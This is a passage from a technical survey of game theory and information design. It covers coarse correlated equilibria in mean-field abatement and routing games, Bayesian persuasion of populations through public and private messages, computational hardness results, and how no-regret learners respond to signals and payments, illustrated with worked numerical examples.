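Write z for the mean of Z and σ² for its variance. A country that opts out can save effort by falling behind the average, mostly near the end, when there is little time left to pay for it. This is worth z² tanh(√ε T)/(2√ε) after the reputational cost of lagging behind. But the country doesn't know Z, so it misses the true path by more and more as time goes on, at an expected cost of εσ²T³/6. It does avoid the extra cost σ²T/2 of an effort that varies with the draw. Committing is therefore at least as good as opting out when

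σ²(εT³/3 − T) ≥ z² tanh(√ε T)/√ε

Campi and colleagues state the two coefficients as integrals, which simplify to these expressions. For any positive z, the condition can hold only if εT² exceeds 3, which means that countries must care enough about their reputation over a long enough period. If εT² does exceed 3, a large enough variance makes any mean slope acceptable. The mediator creates uncertainty that hurts outsiders, and offers those who commit relief from it.

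The randomness has a price, since abatement costs are convex and benefits are concave. The gain over the Nash equilibrium is

(T²/2)z(a − bm₀) − ½(z² + σ²)(bT³/3 + T)

When εT² exceeds 3, some device of this kind has a positive gain if and only if a > bm₀, meaning that abatement beyond the starting level still has some benefit. For the values in Campi and colleagues' plots (T = 5, a = 2, b = 1, ε = 1 and m₀ = 0.1), the formulas give the following results.

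| | Mean slope z | Variance σ² | Gain over Nash | Expected average abatement at T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| The device they plot | 0.6 | 0.06 | 4.45 | 3.10 |
| Best device with a straight path | 0.495 | 0.0067 | 5.88 | 2.58 |
| Planner (curved path) | – | – | 7.22 | 1.97 |

The best straight-path device achieves 81 percent of the planner's gain. It needs only a coin toss between slopes of 0.41 and 0.58. Raising z beyond 0.495 increases abatement but lowers the payoff. A mediator might still do this if abatement has benefits that the countries' payoffs don't include.

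### Few large countries and many small ones

Moulin, Ray and Sen Gupta (2014) study a static two-player game with quadratic payoffs in which advance commitment does better than the only correlated equilibrium. A static abatement game of the same general type shows how this can happen without any reputational penalty. Each of n countries chooses an amount of abatement q once and receives aq̄ − (b/2)q̄² − ½q², where q̄ is the average amount. With n = 2, a = 14 and b = 12, both countries choose 1 in the Nash equilibrium and get 7.5 each, while a planner could get them 7.538 each.

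A mediator can toss a coin and assign a contribution of 1.18 to one country and 0.92 to the other. Each country's average payoff is then about 7.526, roughly two thirds of the way to the planner's payoff. The total contribution is the same whichever way the coin lands. If a country opts out, its partner's contribution still depends on the coin, but the country can no longer offset the changes with its own, so the total becomes risky. With these payoffs, the risk is just large enough to deter countries from opting out.

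This deterrent depends on each country making up a large part of the total. For n countries, no device beats the Nash equilibrium unless b > n², so with b = 12 the method works for two or three countries but fails for four. Campi and colleagues report that in earlier work on static abatement games, the advantage of the best coarse correlated equilibrium also shrinks as the number of players grows. In their own game, which has infinitely many countries, they find that only the Nash equilibrium is left when ε = 0. The gains in the table therefore come from the reputational cost, which makes even a tiny country want to know what the others are doing.

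It also explains why the table doesn't contradict the theorem that coarse correlation is worthless in population games with a convex potential. The hypothesis that fails is convexity. Take a one-period version in which a country that abates x has the private cost ½x² + (ε/2)(q̄ − x)². (The shared benefit drops out, because it is the same whatever a small country does.) Apart from terms common to all actions, the potential is

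Φ = average of ½(1 + ε)x² − (ε/2)q̄²

The potential is 0 if everyone chooses 0 and ½ if everyone chooses 1. If it were convex, it would be at most ¼ when half the population chooses each action. The potential here is ¼ + ε/8 at that point, so it isn't convex when ε is positive. When ε = 0, it no longer exceeds the bound, and the gains disappear. The weaker theorem for monotone games doesn't apply either, since abating more becomes more attractive when others abate more.

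The abatement game has only one Nash equilibrium, with or without the reputational cost. So a unique equilibrium doesn't mean that commitment is useless, and a designer has to check the potential.

### How many agents are enough

Muller and colleagues show that when N agents use a mean-field device, the gain from deviating is at most C/√N, where the constant C depends on the game. Multiplying the number of agents by 100 therefore divides the bound by only 10. If the bound were 2 minutes a day for 100 commuters, it would be 0.2 minutes for 10,000.

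The square root comes from averaging independent noise. In the abatement game with the values above, a complying country misses the drawn path by a random amount with a variance of about 1. The average over N countries is off by about 1/√N, which is 0.1 for 100 countries and 0.01 for 10,000. The two paths of the best coin-toss device end 0.82 apart, so with 100 countries, noise is unlikely to make them hard to distinguish.

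The bound applies to games with discrete time and finitely many states and actions. In their continuous-time paper, Campi and colleagues have the mediator draw a path and then draw each agent's strategy independently, given the path. They prove that the possible gain from opting out tends to zero as N grows, but they don't show how fast, so a designer can't use the theorem to work out how large the population in a continuous-time game needs to be.

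### What holds agents to their word

All these definitions of coarse correlation assume that an agent who has committed must carry out whatever she is told, but they include nothing that makes her do so. If she delegates the action itself, for example by letting a car drive the route that the mediator picks, she has no later decision to make. Otherwise, she hears her instructions and can decide not to follow them.

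In the abatement game, the instructions reveal Z to every committed country, so a country that withdraws at that point knows exactly how the average will change. It can fall behind and gain Z² tanh(√ε T)/(2√ε), which is about Z²/2 with the values above. For the best coin-toss device, this gain is at most 0.17, while each country gains 5.88 from the whole scheme. A deposit of 0.17 that a country forfeits if it withdraws would therefore be enough to keep everyone in, provided that somebody can detect the withdrawal and keep the money.

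Without a deposit, the scheme fails however small the gain from withdrawing. One country's departure doesn't change the average, so the country keeps its share of the 5.88 either way. Countries have no reason to withdraw only when Z is zero, which is the Nash equilibrium.

A mediator might try to prevent this by disguising Z with private recommendations. The one-period version shows why that can't work. A country that hears the recommendation q does best to abate ε/(1 + ε) times the average it now expects. If countries obey, q must equal this amount for every recommendation. Multiplying by q and averaging over all draws and countries gives

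average of q² = ε/(1 + ε) × average of q q̄

Within any one draw, the average of q is q̄, so the average of q q̄ equals the average of q̄², which is no larger than the average of q². The average of q² is then at most a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of itself, so it must be zero. Nobody abates, so the mediator's influence in this game came entirely from binding commitment.

Commitment matters less in other games. In the two-action El Farol bar game, people would follow the best device without any commitment. In the three-action game, the temptation is 0.05 on each C day. A designer who plans to rely on commitment can calculate the gain from withdrawing after each recommendation. The scheme needs a penalty equal to the largest of these gains.

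### Letting agents decide in every period

A mediator who can't bind agents may also be unable to plan far ahead, because conditions change. *Mean Field Correlated Imitation Learning* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) proposes an adaptive mean-field correlated equilibrium for this case. In each period, the mediator draws a new signal from a published distribution, then draws a recommended action for each agent from a published rule that depends on her state and the signal. Each agent sees only her own recommended action and uses it to update her beliefs about the signal, as the commuters with the phone service do. In equilibrium, no agent in any state or period gains by deviating from her recommended action.

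Their example has tourists who start in one city and travel between two others, L and R, over two days. They like company, so their payoff is the share of tourists in the same place. Each day, a mapping app draws one of two equally likely signals. On the first day, it sends two thirds of the tourists to L under one signal and one third under the other. A tourist who is told "L" believes with probability 2/3 that the majority is going there. She expects 5/9 of the crowd in L and 4/9 in R, so she follows the advice. If tourists knew both days' signals from the start, and the signals favoured L and then R, each tourist would plan to go to L and then R, whatever the app told her personally.

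Under Muller and colleagues' definition, an agent sees only her own policy, although Zhao and colleagues say that earlier definitions let agents see the full sequence of signals at the outset. But her policy includes instructions for later periods, which can be evidence about later draws. Drawing a new signal each period keeps her from learning about those draws early. Zhao and colleagues prove that an adaptive equilibrium exists when payoffs and movements between states are bounded and vary continuously with the population's distribution. They also prove that every mean-field Nash equilibrium can be turned into an adaptive equilibrium.

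They also try to infer the agents' policy, and the signal behind it, from observed behaviour. They test their method on data about car journeys between six places in London, using log loss, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. Their method scores between 0.05 and 1.60 depending on the place, while two methods that assume a Nash equilibrium score between 4.5 and 12.5. Those two methods did much worse than treating all six places as equally likely destinations, which would score about 1.8, so the comparison is weak evidence that London's drivers were responding to a correlated signal.

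## Designing what a population is told about an uncertain state

Recommendations alone can't shorten trips on a road network when everyone knows the travel times. A sender who also knows about an accident, a test result or tomorrow's demand has information to offer, and can choose how much of it to reveal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how to make that choice when the sender commits to a disclosure rule in advance.

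Kamenica and Gentzkow's "Bayesian Persuasion" starts with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially put the chance of guilt at 30 percent. The prosecutor chooses what kind of investigation to run but must report its result in full. If the investigation always incriminates the guilty and clears four in seven of the innocent, it incriminates 60 percent of defendants, half of them guilty. An incriminating result then means a 50 percent chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, even though she knows that 70 percent of all defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions. With a fully accurate investigation she would convict 30 percent, and with no investigation she would convict nobody.

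### From beliefs to messages

For a population that hears public messages, the method has four steps.

1. Write down the prior probability of each state.
2. For each possible belief, find what the population would do. After a public message everyone has the same belief, so the flow is a Wardrop equilibrium of the game with costs averaged over that belief.
3. Plot the sender's payoff from that flow against the belief.
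4. Find the smallest concave function that is nowhere below the plot, called the concave closure. With two states, this is like stretching a string over the top of the graph. The height of the string at the prior is the highest average payoff that any public message can achieve.

The last step works because a message rule splits the prior into several posteriors, whose average must equal the prior. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes's rule imposes no other restriction. A sender can therefore pick any posteriors that average to the prior and then construct messages that produce them.

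An example from Koessler and colleagues shows how this works without congestion. Action a costs 0 in a good state and 1 in a bad state, and the two states are equally likely. Action b always costs 1/3. The sender wants people to take action a. Without information, action a costs 1/2 on average, so everyone takes action b. If the sender always reveals the state, everyone takes action a in the good state, which occurs half the time.

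Let p be the probability that people assign to the bad state, which is also the expected cost of a. They take a if p is at most 1/3, so the sender's payoff is 1 up to that point and 0 beyond it. A string pulled tight over the graph of this payoff is level up to p = 1/3, then falls in a straight line to 0 at p = 1. At the prior, p = ½, its height is (1 − ½)/(1 − 1/3) = 3/4.

The string touches the graph on either side of the prior at 1/3 and 1, so these are the posteriors the sender aims for. They average to the prior of ½ if the first occurs three quarters of the time. The sender produces them by recommending a always in the good state and half the time in the bad state, and recommending b otherwise. A person who hears "b" knows the state is bad, while a person who hears "a" puts the chance of the bad state at ¼ ÷ ¾ = 1/3 and is just willing to take a.

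| What the sender reveals | How often everyone takes a | People's average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 1/3 |
| The state | 50% | 1/6 |
| The partial message | 75% | 1/3 |

People are no better off with the partial message than with no message, so the whole benefit goes to the sender. Those who hear "a" are indifferent between obeying and not, and the calculation assumes that they do what the sender prefers. A cautious sender could recommend a on only 40 percent of bad days. Everyone would then take a 70 percent of the time, and those who heard "a" would save about 0.05 by obeying. The sender also needs a margin for error in the prior. If people believed that the bad state had a 60 percent chance, the original message would leave them at p = 3/7, and nobody would take a.

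The shape of the graph often shows which policy is best, without any drawing. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best if the sender's payoff is convex in the belief, and that silence is best if it is concave. In the commuter example, where an accident adds 15 minutes to the bridge trip, the share on the bridge is ½ − p/4 when people put the chance of an accident at p. A company that collects a toll from each car on the bridge can't gain from any public message, because this share is linear in p and so averages 45 percent whatever the message. An ambulance service wants to minimise the expected traffic on the bridge during accidents, which is p(½ − p/4). The service's payoff is the negative of this concave expression, so it is convex, and the service should always report the truth. On accident mornings, 45 percent of commuters use the bridge if they hear nothing, 37.5 percent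 if they see the vague "delays" sign, and 25 percent if they know the truth.

### The obedience constraint with a state

The graph method covers public messages. Private messages are easier to handle as recommendations, as in games without an uncertain state. Bergemann and Morris introduced the Bayes correlated equilibrium in 2016. It requires that the recommendations satisfy the obedience constraints and that the states occur with their prior probabilities, as described in *The Core of Bayesian Persuasion* (Doval and Eilat, 2023). Bergemann and Morris proved that these equilibria include every outcome that could arise under any arrangement of who knows what about the state. A designer can therefore search over recommendations without listing all the possible messages.

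Koessler and colleagues adapt this to infinite populations. Let λ(θ) be the prior probability of state θ, and let the sender draw a flow y from a distribution μ(y | θ) that may depend on the state. The obedience constraint for each pair of actions a and b is

Σ_θ λ(θ) ∫ y_a c_a(y, θ) dμ(y | θ) ≤ Σ_θ λ(θ) ∫ y_a c_b(y, θ) dμ(y | θ)

The inequality is the same as before, except that an agent who hears "a" has to weigh up states as well as flows. A device that satisfies all these constraints is a Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium. The best device still solves a linear programme. With n actions and k states, there is a best device that uses at most k(n² + 1) flows.

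The constraint also prevents the sender in the example from recommending action a more than half the time in the bad state. Suppose the sender always recommends a in the good state and recommends it with probability α in the bad state. The left side is ½ × 0 + ½ × α × 1 = α/2. The right side is ½ × 1/3 + ½ × α × 1/3 = (1 + α)/6. The inequality therefore becomes 3α ≤ 1 + α, or α ≤ ½. The same calculation applies to private messages if α is the average share of people who hear "a" in the bad state. No message of any kind can therefore raise the average share of people taking action a above 75 percent.

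An outsider can use this kind of bound to judge a signal already in use. Doval and Eilat consider an analyst who knows the prior and how often people take each action, but not what they do in each state. In the example, people take action a only if they give the good state a probability of at least 2/3. Since beliefs average to the prior, 2/3 times the frequency of a can't exceed the prior of ½, so people can take a at most 75 percent of the time, as before. If the analyst saw them take it 80 percent of the time, no information about the state could explain it, so the analyst must have the costs or the prior wrong.

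Koessler and colleagues use the example to show that their theorem about convex potentials doesn't extend to uncertain states. The potential is convex in each state because costs don't depend on the flow. But on half of all days the sender tells everyone to take a, whatever the state. People would refuse if they knew the sender was following this rule, since a costs ½ on average and b only 1/3. They comply because they can't tell those days from the days when the recommendation depends on the state.

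### Two routes and an accident

Das, Kamenica and Mirka (2025) apply Bayesian persuasion to traffic with uncertain road conditions in *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design*, which first appeared in 2017. They show that well-chosen information can reduce congestion and improve welfare. In the commuter example, every public report about the accident leaves the average trip at 31 minutes, but private messages can shorten it.

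Drivers ignore the delay they cause to others, so on a clear morning half of them take the bridge instead of the ideal five twelfths. A planner would like to move some of them to the tunnel, but they won't go if they know the morning is clear, because the bridge would then be faster.

Suppose the service instead sends "bridge" to 47 percent of phones on clear mornings and 35 percent on accident mornings, and "tunnel" to the rest. A commuter who receives "tunnel" puts the chance of an accident at about 24 percent. If she took the bridge instead, she would save 1.8 minutes on a clear morning and lose 5.7 minutes on an accident morning, so on average she would gain nothing. A commuter who receives "bridge" puts the chance of an accident at about 16 percent and strictly prefers the bridge. The average trip falls by 11 seconds to 30.82 minutes, which saves 100,000 commuters a total of about 300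 hours a morning.

These are the best flows that satisfy the obedience constraints. A planner who could give orders would send only 29 percent to the bridge after an accident. The service sends more because a slower bridge on those mornings makes people more willing to follow the advice "tunnel". The scheme treats people unequally on any one day, since those who hear "tunnel" average 31.2 minutes and those who hear "bridge" average 30.4. The service can even this out over time by choosing at random who gets which message.

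A more serious accident gives the planner more leverage. The table compares the original delay with a 40-minute delay that also occurs on one morning in five.

| Average trip in minutes | Accident adds 15 | Accident adds 40 |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 31.00 | 32.67 |
| Full disclosure, which is also the best public message | 31.00 | 32.00 |
| Best private messages | 30.82 | 31.58 |
| Direct command | 30.65 | 31.58 |

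With the longer delay, private messages do as well as direct command, because the risk of losing 40 minutes keeps people in the tunnel on clear mornings even when the bridge is 5 minutes faster. In this example, obedient recommendations can produce the planner's flows whenever an accident adds more than about 36 minutes. *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a fair private policy to reach the system optimum in transport networks.

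### One announcement or many messages

Unlike an announcement, private messages can give different people different beliefs about the state and control how many people act at once. Correlated messages can do both, while independent messages, which the sender draws separately at random for each person with odds that depend on the state, can do only the first.

The sender's objective determines how much this matters. Suppose the sender in the example with actions a and b needs a quorum, a minimum share of people taking a. Whatever type of message the sender uses, on average at most half the people can hear "a" in the bad state.

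| How often the sender reaches the quorum | Quorum of 45% | Quorum of two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| One public message | 75% | 75% |
| Independent private messages | 100% | 50% |
| Correlated private messages | 100% | 87.5% |

For the lower quorum, the sender can recommend *a* to 45 percent of people on every bad day. An announcement persuades more people than this quorum needs, but only on half of bad days. For the higher quorum, independent messages are worse than an announcement because, in a large population, they recommend *a* to the same share of people on every bad day, and that share can't exceed one half. With correlated messages, the sender can recommend *a* to exactly two thirds of people on three quarters of bad days and to nobody on the rest.

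Correlating commuters' messages doesn't help in the two-road example. The average trip time is convex in the share on the bridge, and so are the expressions that the obedience constraints keep below zero. Replacing a variable flow in either state with its average therefore shortens the average trip and makes the constraints easier to satisfy, so the service can draw each commuter's message independently.

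Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with No Externalities*, study a sender trying to persuade many people, who each choose between two actions and whose payoffs don't depend on what the others do. They show that the best private scheme can beat the best public one by a factor that grows as a power of the number of people. Suppose a manager needs just one of 100 investors, a project has a 1 percent chance of being good, and investors put money in if they think it at least 50 percent likely to be good. A public message can persuade them at most 2 percent of the time. With private messages, the manager can recommend a good project to everyone and a bad one to a single investor chosen at random. An investor who hears the recommendation thinks the project slightly more likely to be good than bad, so the manager always gets an investor.

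If the manager draws the messages independently, the chance of at least one investment is about 64 percent, which is close to a general guarantee. Dughmi and Xu prove that with two states, independent messages can achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 percent, of what the best private scheme achieves, if the sender always likes extra participants but values each one less as their number grows. The same scheme works for every objective of this kind. With m states, a scheme that ignores the objective can't guarantee more than a fraction 1/√(m − 1), which is 10 percent for 101 states. The 63 percent guarantee doesn't cover the quorum, because an extra participant is worth nothing until the number of participants is close to the threshold.

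When people affect each other's costs, giving them different information can help even if the sender only wants to reduce the total cost. Zhou, Nguyen and Xu (2021), in *Algorithmic Information Design in Multi-Player Games*, give an example with two drivers and three roads. One of the first two roads costs 2, and the other is free for a lone driver but costs each driver 1 if both use it. These two roads are equally likely to be the better one. The third road costs slightly less than 1.2.

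If both drivers know the state, they both take the good road, and their total cost is 2. If neither knows, each tries a different one of the first two roads, and the expected total is again 2. The best announcement makes both drivers 80 percent sure which road is good, so one takes that road and the other takes the third, for an expected total just under 1.6. The sender does better by telling only one driver the truth. The informed driver takes the good road, and the uninformed driver takes the third because guessing would cost 1.5 on average. The total is then just under 1.2, the minimum possible.

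A public announcement works as well as private messages when people are alike, don't affect each other, and the sender only cares about the average number who act. It can also work as well when people differ. *Public Bayesian Persuasion* (Castiglioni, Celli and Gatti, 2020) gives an example with three voters and a candidate whose position is equally likely to be A, B or C. Each voter likes a different position, values the candidate at 1 if they hold it and −1 otherwise, and values the rival at −¼. The candidate needs two votes to win. Without information, each voter expects −1/3 from the candidate, so nobody votes for them. If voters learn the position, only one votes for the candidate. But if the sender truthfully announces one position the candidate does not hold, chosen at random from the two, the voters who like the other positions each see a fifty-fifty chance of getting theirs. They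 expect 0 from the candidate, which is better than −¼, so both vote for them. The candidate always wins, so private messages couldn't improve the result.

Information that spreads from person to person falls between a public announcement and a private message. *Persuasion in Networks* (Zhang, 2024) models an infinite population in which some people already believe in a product and others are sceptical. The sender gives a message to a few people, who pass it on if it persuades them. The sender wants to reach the sceptics without giving believers a reason to doubt, but this usually fails because believers are at least as likely to get the message. Zhang finds that a risk-neutral or risk-seeking sender should use public messages unless the sceptics have sufficiently more connections than the believers. A risk-averse sender may prefer the network, because people who hear nothing can't tell whether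 the news was bad or simply didn't reach them. This lets the sender release good news more often, although fewer people see it each time.

*Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a sender can do everything private messages allow without a separate channel to each person. Each person sees some of the sender's channels, and the result holds if nobody sees all the channels that someone else sees. The method resembles secret sharing in cryptography. To send a digit to someone who watches two channels, the sender adds a random digit to it, then puts the random digit on one channel and the last digit of the sum on the other, so that either channel alone looks random.

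The number of channels needed grows only logarithmically with the number of people. With 20 channels, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 of them, so each of the 100,000 commuters could watch a different set of 10. The arrangement works only while the commuters don't share their messages with each other.

### What a computer can find

A city with two roads and two states gives a small linear programme, however many commuters it has, because they all face the same costs. The problem gets harder with many kinds of people, many states or many options. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. No such algorithm exists for an NP-hard problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

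Dughmi and Xu prove that it is NP-hard to approximate the best public scheme to within any constant factor, even when people don't affect each other and the sender's payoff is a sum over those who act. Unless P = NP, this rules out a fast algorithm that guarantees even 1 percent of the best payoff in every case. A public announcement gives everyone the same belief about the state, and the sender must choose which people that belief will persuade, with 2⁵⁰ possible groups when there are 50 different people.

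Private messages avoid this problem because each person has her own obedience constraint. Dughmi and Xu find the best private scheme in polynomial time when the sender cares only about how many people act, or when each extra participant adds at least as much as the last. If extra participants add less and less, their method guarantees about 63 percent of the best payoff, minus an error as small as the sender likes. Babichenko and colleagues give a family of objectives for which finding the best scheme is tractable when messages are purely public or purely private, but NP-hard in the intermediate case where people see overlapping sets of channels.

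Castiglioni and colleagues show that, for small enough ε, a public scheme doesn't by itself become easier to find if people will obey even when doing so lowers their payoff by ε. Their result assumes the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time. Under this assumption, any algorithm that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best payoff needs at least quasi-polynomial time, roughly n raised to the power log n, even for voters choosing between two candidates. For n = 1,000, n to the power log₂ n is about 10³⁰, compared with 10⁹ for n³ and about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ.

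They also give an algorithm that takes about this long. It solves a linear programme over only those beliefs whose probabilities are multiples of 1/k, for a moderate k. This restriction loses little, provided the sender accepts slightly imperfect obedience and can evaluate the payoff from each belief. Faster methods exist for special cases. Castiglioni and colleagues report that Xu showed in 2019 how to find the best public scheme in polynomial time for two actions and a fixed number of states, under a mild technical condition. A city that distinguishes only "clear", "accident" and "closed" would be such a case if its residents didn't affect each other's costs.

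Zhou and colleagues study agents who do affect each other, using singleton congestion games, where each agent picks one resource and does worse as more agents pick it. They compute the best public and private schemes exactly in polynomial time when the number of resources is fixed. A direct linear programme for private messages would need a variable for every combination of recommendations, or 2¹⁰⁰ variables for 100 agents and two resources. They instead track what each agent would believe about the others' choices, then show how to draw recommendations that match those beliefs. For public messages, they assume that agents settle on the best available equilibrium.

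With many resources, they prove that no algorithm for public messages can guarantee an arbitrarily small error in time polynomial in both the problem's size and the inverse of the error, unless P = NP. This holds whichever equilibrium the agents play. The result doesn't rule out an algorithm that is fast for a fixed error, such as 10 percent, but slows down sharply as the error shrinks. For private messages, they show only that one standard route to an efficient algorithm is NP-hard. Whether the problem itself is hard remains open, even when there is only one state.

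Zhou and colleagues also survey results for infinitely many drivers. Bhaskar and colleagues showed that the best public message is hard to compute in general networks with linear delays. Griesbach and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for parallel roads with linear delays and a fixed number of states.

### How far a message can beat the truth

A designer who can't compute the best scheme can always publish the state. Nachbar and Xu (2020), in *The Power of Signaling*, bound the resulting loss when the designer wants to minimise total cost. Their bound uses the price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost achievable by dictating everyone's actions. If r is the largest price of anarchy in any state, the total cost under full disclosure is at most r times that under the best scheme, whether that scheme uses public messages, private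 messages or private messages with advance commitment.

No scheme can cost less than the average, over states, of the lowest possible cost. With full disclosure, agents play an equilibrium in each state whose cost is at most r times the lowest possible cost in that state. Averaging over states proves the bound.

For the commuters with a 40-minute accident delay, the price of anarchy is 30/29.58 = 1.014 on clear mornings and 40/39.58 = 1.011 after an accident. The city therefore knows, before designing any messages, that they can cut travel time by at most about 1.4 percent compared with full disclosure. In networks with linear delays, the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3, so messages can cut travel time by at most a quarter compared with full disclosure.

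Nachbar and Xu prove that the bound is tight, and a small network shows how a message can reach it. Half the drivers live beside a road whose delay equals the share of all drivers on it. The others have their own road with a fixed delay of 1, and can also get to the first road by either of two links. One link takes no time and the other takes 2, and the fast link varies from day to day. If drivers know which link is fast, everyone takes the first road and has a delay of 1. If they don't, the second group expects a delay of 1 on either link, so they stay on their own road. The average delay is then ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = ¾, the lowest possible, so it is best to tell drivers nothing about the links.

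Silence is risky as a general policy, though. Nachbar and Xu show that the improvement a signal can make over no information has no similar bound. If one of two roads has cost 0 and the other has cost 1, and drivers don't know which is which, their average cost is ½. Telling them the truth reduces it to 0.

The bound also assumes that the sender wants to minimize the population's total cost. In the example with actions a and b, full disclosure gives the population the lowest possible cost, so r = 1. A sender who wants people to choose action a still gains by switching from full disclosure to the partial message, which doubles the population's average cost from 1/6 to 1/3.

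## Getting a learning population to reach the intended outcome

So far, each agent has known the published odds and worked out her best reply. If agents instead repeat actions that have worked well, the sender can still predict that they will play an approximate equilibrium when their regret is low, but it may not be the one the sender wants.

### What low regret guarantees

Suppose a population has played the same game for 200 days, and a device picks one of those days at random and recommends actions in the proportions that people chose that day. Muller and colleagues call this device the empirical play. An agent who ignores the device and always takes action b gets b's average payoff over the 200 days, while an agent who follows it gets the population's average payoff. The first payoff minus the second is the population's average regret for not having always taken b. External regret is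 the largest such regret over all fixed actions, so it is at most ε a day exactly when the empirical play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε.

By the same reasoning, swap regret, which compares past play with rules that replace one action with another, is at most ε a day exactly when the empirical play is a correlated equilibrium to within ε. For a continuum of agents with bounded payoffs, Muller and colleagues prove that as either kind of average regret tends to zero, the empirical play approaches the matching set of equilibria. The coarse version also requires that an equilibrium exists. Game theorists have long known the equivalent results for finitely many players.

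Neither result determines which equilibrium the population will approach. In the Suits game, where the payoff from wearing a fashion is the share of people wearing it, people have no external or swap regret under any of the three Nash equilibria or the public coin, so replacing external regret with swap regret doesn't rule out any of them.

### Three learning algorithms

Earlier proofs that mean-field learners reach a Nash equilibrium needed special conditions, such as monotonicity. Muller and colleagues drop these conditions and settle for correlated or coarse correlated equilibria. They study three algorithms for games with finitely many states, actions and periods.

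In online mirror descent, agents keep a running score for each action in each state. They update each score by adding the action's latest payoff, including the later payoffs it leads to, and choose actions with probabilities that rise exponentially with the scores. In joint fictitious play, the population finds the policy that would have done best against its whole history, and plays an equal mixture of all the policies found this way so far. In continuous time, average external regret falls in proportion to 1/t under both algorithms.

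The third algorithm, policy-space response oracles (PSRO), starts from a small pool of policies. An inner routine learns a correlation device over the pool, and an outer routine computes the best reply to that device and adds it to the pool. The process stops when no new policy helps. If the inner routine controls external regret, PSRO finds an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. If the inner routine controls swap regret, and the outer routine computes a separate best reply to each recommendation, PSRO finds an approximate correlated equilibrium. PSRO is more useful as a tool for a designer who can simulate a population than as a description of how commuters learn.

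Muller and colleagues ran the algorithms on three simulated one-shot games. In the earlier three-action game, where C's payoff is always 0.05 lower than A's, mirror descent eliminated C and ended at A or B, depending on where it started. In a second game, C's disadvantage shrinks to zero as players stop choosing B. Mirror descent ended at B if more than half the population started at B, and otherwise at a mixture of A and C that depended on the starting point. Joint fictitious play eliminated C.

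These results limit what a mediator can expect from learning. Muller and colleagues prove that mirror descent eventually stops using any action that is worse than another by a fixed margin, and that joint fictitious play uses dominated policies at most a fraction 1/T of the time after T periods. The scheme that sends everyone to C on 20 days out of 21 is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but neither algorithm would reach it.

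The third game was a version of rock, paper, scissors with wins and losses of different sizes. Its only Nash equilibrium splits the population about 21, 30 and 49 percent across the three moves, but mirror descent and joint fictitious play both circled instead of settling. In continuous time, the average flow over one full circuit of mirror descent equals the equilibrium split. A sender who looked only at monthly averages might therefore think the population had settled.

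### A brief push in the Suits game

Mirror descent makes it easy to follow the effect of a single signal. In the Suits game with a step size of 1, each person multiplies her weight on a fashion by e raised to that fashion's latest payoff. If a share y wears A today, the share tomorrow is

y e^y / (y e^y + (1 − y) e^(1−y))

An even split between the two fashions stays even. Suppose one announcement changes how people rate them, so that 55 percent wear A, and the sender then makes no more announcements.

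| Days after the signal | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent wearing A | 55.0 | 57.5 | 61.1 | 66.2 | 73.0 | 81.1 | 88.9 | 94.5 | 97.7 | 99.1 |

Near the even split, the majority's lead grows by about half each day. A push a hundred times smaller would therefore produce the same result about 11 days later. A signal that changed what people wore for one day, but not how they rated the fashions, would also work. The share would fall back to 52.5 percent the next day and then climb, passing 99 percent on day 12.

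The even split wouldn't have lasted even without the signal. If 100,000 people choose independently, chance alone moves the split by about 0.16 of a percentage point a day, and these deviations would grow to 5 points in roughly ten days. The signal therefore determines which fashion wins and makes it win slightly sooner, so a permanent even split may be the wrong baseline for measuring the signal's influence.

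The timing of a signal matters more than its strength. After 30 days, A's score leads B's by about 26 points. Even if the sender got everyone to wear B for a day, the lead would shrink by only 1 point, so it would take about 26 such days to undo the effect of a single announcement made at the start.

### Why the push fades on a road

In equilibrium, half the commuters take the bridge. If a signal raises that share to 55 percent, the bridge trip takes 32 minutes and the tunnel trip 29, so commuters learn to shift back toward the tunnel. If they learn by exponential weights with a step size of 0.01 per minute, the bridge's share falls to 54.3 percent the next day, 53.6 percent the day after, and about 51 percent after ten days.

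Any no-regret learners behave similarly in a game with a convex potential, at least on average. The average potential exceeds its minimum by no more than the average regret, by the inequality behind the convex-potential theorem. For the commuters, the excess is 30(y_B − ½)². If their average regret is 0.3 minutes, the root-mean-square difference between the bridge's share and one half is at most 10 percentage points. As regret tends to zero, the average trip returns to 30 minutes.

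The result depends on regret vanishing, which doesn't always happen. With a step size of 1 per minute, the same commuters overreact, and soon almost all of them take the bridge one day and almost none the next. Their trips average 45 minutes, although a commuter who always took the bridge or always took the tunnel would have averaged 30. Their regret stays at 15 minutes a day, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

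### Paying learners to follow

If a population has settled on fashion B but the sender wants everyone in fashion A, the sender could add payments. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2023) studies a mediator who watches a few no-regret learners and can recommend actions and pay the learners, but cannot fine them.

No fixed total budget works over a long enough horizon. If the mediator can spend at most 50 per person in total, a person who ignores every payment has a regret of at most 50. Over 10,000 days, that is an average of at most 0.005 a day, which tends to zero as the horizon grows. A no-regret learner can therefore ignore the mediator. The budget has to keep growing, but it can grow slowly enough for the average payment to tend to zero.

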